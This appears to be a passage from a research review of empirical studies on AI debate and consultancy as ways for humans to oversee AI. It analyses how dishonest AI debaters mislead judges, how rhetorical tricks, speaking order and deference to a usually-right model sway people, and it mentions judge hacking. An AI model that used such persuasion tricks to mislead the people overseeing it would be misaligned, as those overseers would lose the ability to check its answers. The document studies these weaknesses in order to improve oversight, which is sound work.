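These results conflict with one part of the NYU study, in which Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4 and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used, and it lied poorly. Judges did better when the AI consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

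Choosing the best of several drafts can't fully explain why Khan and colleagues did better. Their first trial used GPT-4 without this step, yet judges who read debate transcripts were 86% to 92% accurate across all their GPT-4 experiments. Different prompts may explain some of the gap. The NYU questions may also have been harder, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

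### Do more persuasive debaters help judges find the truth?

Irving and Askell hoped that the most convincing argument would be a true one. If so, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this by building 20 debaters from four language models. They varied how many drafts a debater wrote before choosing one, and whether it revised its speech after criticism. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, and the researchers converted each debater's win rate into an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess.

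Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was therefore more accurate if the debater had a high rating. But as consultants became more persuasive, they gained most when defending the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael praised this experiment but criticised its judge, which accepted the consultant's claim about 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 90% of claims, whether true or false, will be right half the time, which is close to the model judges' 54%. This one model's tendency to accept claims may therefore explain much of the poor result for consultancy. Michael said the finding for debate held up in his group's follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*,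 which used a better-calibrated model judge.

There is much less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human verdicts on debates by two weaker debaters, built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Judges were less accurate after these debates than after the GPT-4 ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results, even though model judges had rated one much higher than the other. The researchers concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them, so a trend measured with model judges may not hold for people.

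The stronger debaters were more persuasive, but they also used more genuine quotations, and GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer, so judges may have been more accurate because they had better evidence. Khan and colleagues warned that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also a weaker form of optimization than training a model to win, which led the critic to exploit the judge in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment.

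### The abandoned code debates

Hiding a story from judges creates an artificial gap in knowledge, because anyone who read the story would know as much as the debaters. The NYU group wanted to test a gap in understanding. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have people who couldn't program judge questions about code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output the function would produce. Language models argued for the answers, and the judge could check facts with a search engine.

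The team ran two pilots with five judges who had already worked for Khan and colleagues. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4-Turbo argued about easy problems, and the judges got eight debates and all ten consultancies right. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder problems, and the judges got eight debates and nine consultancies right.

These numbers are too small to show whether debate or consultancy works better. The team stopped mainly because it couldn't get the models to argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions, and because the models on both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. It had wanted to imitate an AI system that can exploit people's ignorance, but these consultants fooled almost no one. One had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for the text "Hello world". It appealed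 to the function's abstract and metaphorical sense of how sentences begin, and the judge wasn't persuaded. Another judge worked out an easy function step by step without needing the models.

Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned a function that appears to convert a number into another base. One of the two answers was 22, which is 8 written in base 3. But the code subtracts where a correct conversion would divide, so it returns 222. Someone who recognises what the function is supposed to do could easily choose 22 by mistake.

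The models argued badly for wrong answers largely because developers had trained them to be helpful and honest. GPT-4-Turbo stayed vague even when the team's instructions pushed it to discuss the values of particular variables. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed all such wording. On easy questions, it often still refused or switched sides and defended the right answer. It defended wrong answers more readily on hard questions, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on those.

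The team tried to make the arguments more concrete by giving each model a step-by-step record of the program running. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered the record to fit the wrong answer. The models still made obvious mistakes. The judges rarely used the search engine, and some searched only for a variable name, which means nothing outside that piece of code. This worried the team because a more capable dishonest model could invent a consistent but false set of rules for the programming language when the judge doesn't look things up.

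The team argues in its postmortem that the pilots are not evidence against debate, because the dishonest models were too weak to test it. That is a fair reading. Irving and Askell had warned that an experiment could falsely appear to succeed because the people in it lied poorly, and here the models lied poorly. But under the team's standard, a setting is valid only when consultants can fool the judge, so researchers who follow it will compare debate with consultancy mainly where consultancy does badly.

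The team thought the design might work with a model that had no honesty training, or one deliberately trained to mislead, and that AI companies could more easily provide such a model. The pilot studies with human judges therefore did not settle whether debate helps when judges lack understanding rather than information. When Kenton and colleagues tested this with model judges, debate helped little or not at all.

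### What became of the group

The code pilots, which probably date from the first half of 2024, are the group's last known experiment with human judges. The follow-up Michael described, from September 2024, used a model judge. In the same talk, he argued that models were still not very good at judging or debating, so making debate work would probably take many people and as much investment as companies put into RLHF. He thought organisations with those resources were most likely to succeed. His own interest had moved to helping people work out what they want from an AI system.

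Bowman already listed both NYU and Anthropic as his affiliations on the 2023 debate study. When the group was still new, he wrote on his NYU page that he was continuing to advise research there but taking no new students. He now says on his personal site that he works on AI safety at Anthropic, is on long-term leave from NYU, and led its Alignment Research Group "during 2022-24". Ethan Perez, who was at NYU for the one-round study, also went to Anthropic. Shi Feng, a postdoctoral researcher who worked on the code debates, became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

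The group still seems to exist. In an announcement dated July 30, 2026, NYU (2026) reported that Microsoft had chosen the group for an alliance of outside teams that test AI systems for weaknesses. The announcement names Bowman and He He, a computer scientist at NYU, as leaders. This conflicts with Bowman's account, so either the description or the date may be wrong. The announcement mentions research on language models but no human studies, and there is no sign elsewhere that the group has run any since 2024.

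Researchers elsewhere have continued to use the group's methods and its list of open questions. Michael and colleagues noted that their judges began with no opinion about the answer, so the study couldn't show whether debate works on people who already hold strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* addressed that question in 2025.

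## What have university studies found since 2025?

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) led the study of judges with strong prior opinions, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Its co-authors included Julian Michael and Shi Feng, who had both worked in the NYU group. In October 2026, researchers in Buenos Aires and Genoa led a study of people with mistaken ideas about science, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The same month, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks can sway human judges towards either side of a debate.

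### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

Salman Rahman and colleagues at UCLA screened 650 people from the online panel Prolific and kept 34 who accepted the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These 68 people judged whether specific claims were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection whose authors had checked them against journal articles. Someone's general view doesn't settle such claims, since a person who believes masks work may still not know whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols as well as surgical ones.

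GPT-4o played either two debaters or a single consultant, with reference sources to cite. Sessions lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session. Removing low-quality sessions left 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
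|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate led to accuracy ten points higher than consultancy, as it had at NYU. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this gap was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by seven points, so the gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The difference between the gaps may be due to chance, since a test of whether the gap depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13).

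The sceptics also began only about two points behind the mainstream judges in the debates, so their general views had hardly affected their answers to these claims. The study shows that debate can help people with strong opinions on a subject, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps people whose opinions lead them to the wrong answer.

In the consultancies, a lone adviser often talked judges out of the right answer. This happened in about half of the 140 sessions where the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In the 83 sessions where the judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, judges changed their minds about three-quarters of the time. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive, but accuracy still fell slightly overall because consultants argued against right answers more often than against wrong ones. Adding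 an opponent gave mainstream judges some protection. They went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Judges' stated confidence was less useful than their verdicts. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Giving 50–50 odds every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

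Participants judged an average of 8.8 debates each, which implies that only about 51 people judged the study's 448 debates. One person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so these verdicts contain less information than verdicts from 448 people would. A modest adjustment for this probably wouldn't remove the ten-point lead, but the cause of the lead is less clear. The debaters cited sources, and the study had no condition in which judges saw only the sources, so it can't show whether the arguments themselves helped.

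### Debates about unfamiliar science

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues in Buenos Aires and Genoa wanted judges with weaker opinions. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten questions about each. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about, for example, whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

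Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words on each side. Others questioned a single consultant. Each person took part only once, so nobody could apply lessons from an earlier debate. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and report keeping 507, although their detailed results add up to 493.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
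|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then talked with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The main claim is based on the 92 people in the second row. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and only four abandoned a right one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). But 53 out of 92 (58%) is not reliably better than tossing a coin, because the 95% interval, about 47% to 67%, includes 50%.

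The group's poor start also makes the gain look bigger. It began at 41.3%, about nine points below every other group. Some participants were presumably guessing, and a group that guesses badly the first time will tend to do better the second time even if it learns nothing. The experiment had no group that simply answered twice, so it can't separate this effect from the debate's effect.

The discussion groups provide better evidence. Their participants also answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and only then talked to anybody. Adding them to the original 92 gives 324 people, of whom 157 (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) afterwards. The final score is reliably above half (95% interval roughly 53% to 64%). Debate probably helped people answer these questions, but by about ten points rather than sixteen.

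Consultancy didn't help. Eighteen people switched from a right answer to a wrong one and 16 from wrong to right, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The comparison with debate isn't quite even. The two debaters could write 600 words between them and the consultant only 300, whereas Michael and colleagues had given their consultant twice as much space to make up for this. But the consultant's judges could ask questions, and those who read a debate could not. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are too close to tell apart with groups of this size. The changes in score differ by about 19 points, which is more convincing, but a simple test gives only p ≈ 0.03 before correcting for multiple tests.

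Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the general statement that matched its answer, which may have made the truth easier to find. In a sample debate about 1970s American policy, one debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other has to maintain that no such aircraft worked, and argues that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Without this rule, a dishonest debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the policy.

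The answer key also has weaknesses. The researchers wrote the statements from sources they considered reliable, but no subject experts checked them. One statement marked true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Did the benefit carry over to related questions?

The 89 people in the table's third row read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate on 1970s policy, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the debated question itself. Carro and colleagues conclude, mainly from this similarity, that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions.

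The data don't establish this. The score of 58.4% was not significantly above 50%. The difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed a large loss of benefit. The questions after the debate also differed from those before it and may have been easier.

Even a clear result would not have answered Irving and Askell's question of whether skill at judging in one subject carries over to another. These participants may have learned that supersonic aircraft exist, which would help them with other questions about such aircraft but wouldn't make them better judges of a debate about medicine.

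### Do groups judge better than individuals?

Irving and Askell had also asked whether groups judge better than individuals. Carro and colleagues tested this after the fact by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

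Weighted voting had the highest final score, but it beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72, and grouping the same people differently could easily have changed that. The advantage over individuals is also small. Of the people who had read a debate, either alone or before discussing it with others, 61.3% were right. If three such people made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. People who have read the same misleading argument won't make mistakes independently, so a real group should do somewhat worse. Still, 47 correct groups out of 72 is better than guessing, while we can't be confident that the 92 individual judges did better than guessing.

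As in consultancy, participants became more confident after discussion without becoming reliably more accurate. When small groups discussed the question in an online chat for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. People who talked with two language models, each arguing for one of the answers, gained about three points in accuracy, which is well within chance, and five in confidence.

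People's stated confidence helped identify the more accurate verdicts. After a debate, 28% of verdicts were given with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were right, so the people who gave them were still overconfident. An overseer could use such a cut-off to decide which verdicts to accept and which questions need more work.

### Can a debater win with style?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater can gain votes by changing how it argues instead of what it argues for. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. Participants read six speeches but not the story itself. Three speeches came from a language model accusing the culprit and three from one accusing an innocent suspect. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the thief's high heels left marks in the carpet, an important clue, but many participants suspected a colonel whose coat had large pockets.

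Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. There were four plain debates, one per story, and 64 in which one side used a rhetorical trick. The trick supported the accusation against the culprit in half of these 64 debates and the accusation against the innocent suspect in the other half. The tricks were excessive length, logical fallacies, needless jargon and anchoring, in which the debater built its later speeches around the facts it had presented first.

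| Trick | Average shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All tricks together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Liu and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only when they analysed the tricks together, and they found no evidence that one trick worked better than another. The study had only 72 to 76 people per trick, too few to settle whether each trick works on its own or whether some work better than others. The excessively long speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so that trick changed the content as well as the style.

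The average of 8.6 points also combines different results for the two speakers. The first speaker was chosen by 70.8% of participants in the plain debates, 66.9% when the first speaker used a trick, and 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The estimated shift is half the gap between the last two figures. Compared with the plain debates, a trick gained the first speaker nothing but gained the second speaker about 21 points. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this difference may be partly chance.

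The 8.6-point figure describes tricks that had already worked on language models, so a trick chosen at random might have less effect. The researchers showed every debate with a trick to six models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the trick and none changed the other way. They rewrote the debates that failed this test. This selection is realistic, however, because training also reinforces whatever wins. An AI system trained directly on human verdicts might find stronger tricks than these.

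A more serious limitation is that debaters couldn't point out when an opponent was padding its case or committing a fallacy. Liu and colleagues added these tricks by rewriting one side's speeches and leaving the other side's unchanged. Debate is supposed to work because opponents can challenge each other in this way. The experiment shows that human judges are vulnerable to tricks that nobody points out, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

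Participants rarely spotted the tricks. They reported noticing bias in 55% of the debates that had a trick and 49% of those that didn't. The 30% who correctly named the side using the trick chose that side less often than other participants did (48% versus 63%). But they were no better at finding the culprit, because the side using the trick was right half the time and recognising a trick made them more suspicious of truthful debaters too.

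### Did it matter who spoke first?

Liu and colleagues report that speaking order had a large effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers say their design balanced speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always went first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain some or all of the gap.

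Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72% solved the quarterback story, but only 29% solved one about a missing briefcase. This may be because people preferred the first speaker, or because the innocent suspect in the briefcase story looked guiltier. Showing the same debates in both orders would help distinguish between these explanations.

Overall, participants were also only about as accurate as if they had guessed. In the plain debates, about 37 of the 72 participants (51%) were right, and accuracy was practically the same when one side used a trick. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing as the rival suspect the innocent person whom readers of the original mystery most often suspected.

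Confidence didn't predict who the better judges were here, though it had in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Participants who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't make people more accurate either. These results are discouraging for Irving and Askell's hope that researchers could find good judges without an answer key, at least by relying on what people report about themselves.

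### Why debate can help and still be open to manipulation

Carro and colleagues measured whether people were right more often after reading a debate than before. Liu and colleagues compared debates with one another and measured how much a trick changed the votes. Both results can be true, because debate can improve judgements on average and still let a skilled debater gain votes unfairly.

Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 59% for the 324 people in the first study. Suppose a trick then shifts nine percentage points of the judges' votes toward the debater who uses it. If only the honest debater uses it, accuracy rises to 68%. If only the dishonest debater does, accuracy falls to 50%, which removes almost all the benefit of the debate. If each case happens equally often, the average stays at 59%. This is also why the tricks in the detective debates changed votes without changing overall accuracy.

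The risk for oversight depends on whether dishonest debaters use tricks more often or more effectively than honest ones. Training could teach both sides the same tricks, and the effects might cancel out. But a debater with weak evidence has more to gain from distracting the judge. Liu and colleagues never had both sides use tricks in the same debate, so their results don't show whether the tricks would more likely cancel out or favor the dishonest side. They also told the models which tricks to use, so the study doesn't show whether models would learn them through training.

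Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to the average case, not the worst case, because their debaters defended assigned statements instead of looking for the claims that judges would find hardest to assess. Better average accuracy is a reason to keep studying debate, but it can't show how well judges would do against a system that had learned their weaknesses (judge hacking).

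Judges in the two studies could also draw on different knowledge. In the science debates, a true argument could remind judges of something they had heard of before, such as Concorde. In the detective debates, judges knew only what the debaters chose to mention about a fictional necklace theft. They also lacked the software-verified quotations that judges had in the NYU debates. Prior knowledge and verified quotations may have helped people in the more successful studies.

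### Do model judges behave like human ones?

Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o judge debates as people do, which would make testing oversight procedures much cheaper. They instructed it to judge as a persona with a particular participant's age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Right after a debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
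| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The models with personas were significantly more accurate than people (78% versus about 70%), and Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such models could help supervise advanced AI systems. The gap also means that the models didn't imitate the participants very well, since a faithful imitation would have been about as accurate as the participants themselves.

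The figures for individual verdicts support this. After debates, models with personas agreed with the people they imitated 66.1% of the time. The researchers compare this with 50%, the rate for random answers, but two judges who are usually right will often agree for that reason alone. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 78%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 61% of questions. The personas therefore added little, and GPT-4o without one agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%. Because people also disagree with each other, the rate at which two people agree about the same debate would be a better baseline than 50%.

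Carro and colleagues found larger differences between people and models. The models were right more often, although the paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models don't. Without any instruction about what to believe, five commercial models scored between 85% and 93% before a debate and between 79% and 96% after it, compared with 57.6% for the 92 people. The models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so they had little room to improve and a debate could easily make them worse. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, which was significant.

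The researchers made models start out wrong by telling them to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. People who really held a false belief improved from 20% to 44%. The models' results may reflect how they followed instructions more than how well they judged, because the researchers told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

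Model judges can favour the first speaker too. Carro and colleagues showed them each debate in both orders, which avoids the problem in the detective debates. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83% of the time when the true argument came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. A researcher who tested a debate format on only one of these models would misjudge how much order affects the other, let alone people.

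Groups of models also behaved differently from groups of people. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Models in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Mixed groups of seven judges, drawn from five models and given different personas, improved from 58% to 64% when they discussed a debate. Discussion made almost no difference for people. The mixed groups varied both the model and the persona, so it is unclear which helped.

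Liu and colleagues preregistered a direct comparison of people and models but dropped it from their analysis. Their published data allow a rough comparison. In the four plain debates, the six models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, and people did so in 51 of 72. Four debates are too few to measure a general difference, but on these four the models would have predicted people's verdicts poorly. Tricks that had swayed at least one model moved people in the same direction on average, so people and models probably share some weaknesses. How many is unknown, because the participants never saw the tricks that had failed on the models.

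## What have independent research groups found?

Most of the university experiments paired judges with advisers who argued for assigned answers. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research studied a more ordinary situation, in which people consult a model they know is usually right. Modulo probably has very few staff and finds collaborators for each project. *Confirmation bias*, the paper by Recchia and six colleagues, doesn't give Modulo's legal form or number of staff, but it lists only Recchia as affiliated with Modulo. The others were at two small organisations and at universities in Nepal and the United States. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded Modulo's sandwiching experiments, also names only Recchia, as the experiments' leader.

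Recchia and colleagues published their paper in March 2026 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), but both of their experiments used OpenAI models from 2023.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the first experiment, 192 people had four questions each and would have done better by copying GPT-3.5's first answers. Judging by the published figures, they abandoned about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong at first.

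The researchers read those 72 conversations to see how people had done it. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 12 more, the participant had made an error entering the answer, already knew it, broke the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or both. By this count, questioning exposed about a fifth of the model's mistakes. It may expose fewer in future, because a model that lies consistently, or is consistently mistaken, won't contradict itself.

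Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Only the group without the arguments was significantly less accurate than the model, but accuracy didn't improve significantly more with the arguments than without them.

When the model was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001). This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and would need to be repeated as a planned test. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same pattern with model judges, but debate also led those judges to reject more of the right answers. Recchia and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy, though people who had read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities.

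### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 British freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban.

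For every question, participants followed the same steps:

1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read an answer written by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

The intervention group also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one task, participants chose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* and explained that *krixa* means "scream". In its research questions, it told people to look up both words, but it also included less useful questions, such as whether Lojban had idioms that might affect the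 translation.

| How people answered | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4 every time | 75% | – |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and its research questions, then research | 73% | 6 points |
| Research without any AI | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions didn't help. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four questions out of 48, which makes it one of the better-powered studies in this field. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations puts the true effect between three points worse and one point better. A benefit large enough to matter is therefore unlikely, at least for these people and questions.

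The research questions may even have lowered accuracy. Among the first 67 participants, the group that received them was significantly less accurate (72% versus 74%), but among the next 39 there was no significant difference. The researchers had changed several things in between, including adding a $15 bonus for each right answer, so it's hard to say why the results differed.

Poor guidance is one likely reason for the failure. For each of the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought at least one of its research questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But on average only 39% of the questions would do so, and GPT-4 was not very good at identifying them, as only 55% of those it marked as high priority were useful. A person who followed the list from top to bottom could easily spend 20 minutes on unhelpful questions.

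The last row of the table comes from ten people the researchers recruited separately, so the comparison isn't randomised. They did about as well on average as people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

The narrow range of scores among people who had only GPT-4's answer suggests that they relied on it heavily. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points. The actual figure was four, which is consistent with people tending to get the same questions right and wrong. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

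### Why did people become more confident in wrong answers?

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and on average more confident again after doing research that was supposed to expose its mistakes. Both increases occurred even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, and the odds they gave it then grew by a factor about twice as large as when it was wrong.

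Participants' explanations suggest that this happened partly because many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One person who couldn't follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

An unsuccessful search for mistakes is some evidence that an answer is right, so it can be rational to become more confident after one. For example, if 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a judge who finds nothing should multiply the odds that the answer is right by about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.60). A judge who finds a contradiction should divide those odds by eight (0.40 ÷ 0.05). Judges of wrong answers would find nothing 60% of the time and a contradiction 40% of the time, so their average confidence should fall on the log-odds scale that Recchia and colleagues used.

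It should fall whatever the exact percentages, if judges know how much weight each kind of finding deserves. It rose in the experiment, so people must have misjudged their evidence. They may have given too much weight to finding nothing, or seen support where there was none.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. That is plausible, but the study's design can't rule out other explanations. The wrong answers were all to questions that had misled GPT-4, and the information people found online about those questions may have been misleading too. A more direct test would randomly assign people to do their research either before or after seeing the model's answer, then compare the two groups on the questions the model got wrong.

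If the bias is real, one remedy is to hide the model's verdict from the judge. Google DeepMind's study of fact-checkers supports this, since raters did better with the AI's search results and quotations than with its verdict and explanation. But hiding the verdict won't help when people can guess it. Someone deciding whether a model is safe already knows the model will probably claim to be safe. The researchers call this implicit consultancy and suggest testing it, for instance by showing judges the model's answer before any oversight procedure begins.

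### Deference can look like oversight

The Modulo researchers reanalyzed Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using transcripts that Bowman and colleagues had shared. Some of the transcripts came from a repeat of the study with a stronger model.

On the exam questions, longer conversations with the assistant went with worse answers. One might expect the opposite if participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the assistant, as Bowman and colleagues thought. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they didn't consult the assistant at all. The data from the stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues took this as a sign that people had deferred to the model on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

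The evidence is indirect, partly because people may have talked longer about harder questions. The 399 conversations also seem to have come from only four people, so one person's habits could strongly affect the result.

The explanation doesn't work for the story questions. Participants rarely knew those answers in advance, and conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. Yet their lead over the model was about as large as on the exam questions, perhaps because they could check quotations against the story. Part of the earlier positive result therefore still holds after the reanalysis.

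The table shows what happens as the model improves in the earlier example, where a person knows 40 of 100 exam answers and copies the model on the other 60.

| Model's score | Right on the 40 familiar questions | Right on the other 60 | Score of person and model together | Gain over the model alone | Model's mistakes that the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 36 | 76 | 16 | 24 |
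| 80 | 36 | 44 | 84 | 4 | 16 |
| 90 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

With the first model, the person adds 16 points because the model misses 16 of the familiar answers. The third model gets all 40 right, so the person adds nothing. The combined score rises from 76 to 90, but all of the improvement comes from the model.

The person never catches a mistake on the 60 unfamiliar questions with any of the models. If the third model lied about those questions, the person would copy every lie, and the combined score could fall as low as 40. An experiment with an honest model would not reveal this risk, because deferring to the model works well as long as it is usually right.

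In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to rule this strategy out by choosing questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. Participants scored 55% before consulting the model, about what they would score if they knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest. If they had then kept the answers they knew and copied the model on the others, they would have scored about 78%. They actually scored 71%, so either they didn't use the strategy much or they couldn't tell which of their own answers to trust.

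### Could researchers learn from the best judges?

Irving and Askell had hoped that researchers could identify good judges and find out what made them good. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues looked for traits that predicted accuracy. People who did better on a numeracy test were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), but numeracy explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Scores on a test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers didn't predict accuracy.

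The researchers also tried to pass the judges' methods on to models. They showed GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 new questions. Imitating one participant, who had held especially long conversations, raised the model's score from its normal 75% to 84.9%. Nobody else's methods helped as much. The researchers suspect that the long exchanges helped mainly by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider, in which case it had not learned anything special about checking claims.

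After the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best people had researched their questions. The trained model then wrote imitation research notes for new questions, but GPT-4o did no better with these notes than when asked the question directly. These failures don't show that good judgement is impossible to teach. The model wrote the notes without actually searching, and only two people supplied the examples. The researchers also didn't try teaching the methods to other people, which is closer to what Irving and Askell had in mind.

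### How far do the null results reach?

Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. They tested two simple kinds of help, on questions with two possible answers, and did not test a debate with several rounds. Their participants were not experts, the topics were specialised, and some participants may not have tried very hard. The researchers add that confirmation bias might be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate, for instance if the judges are experts.

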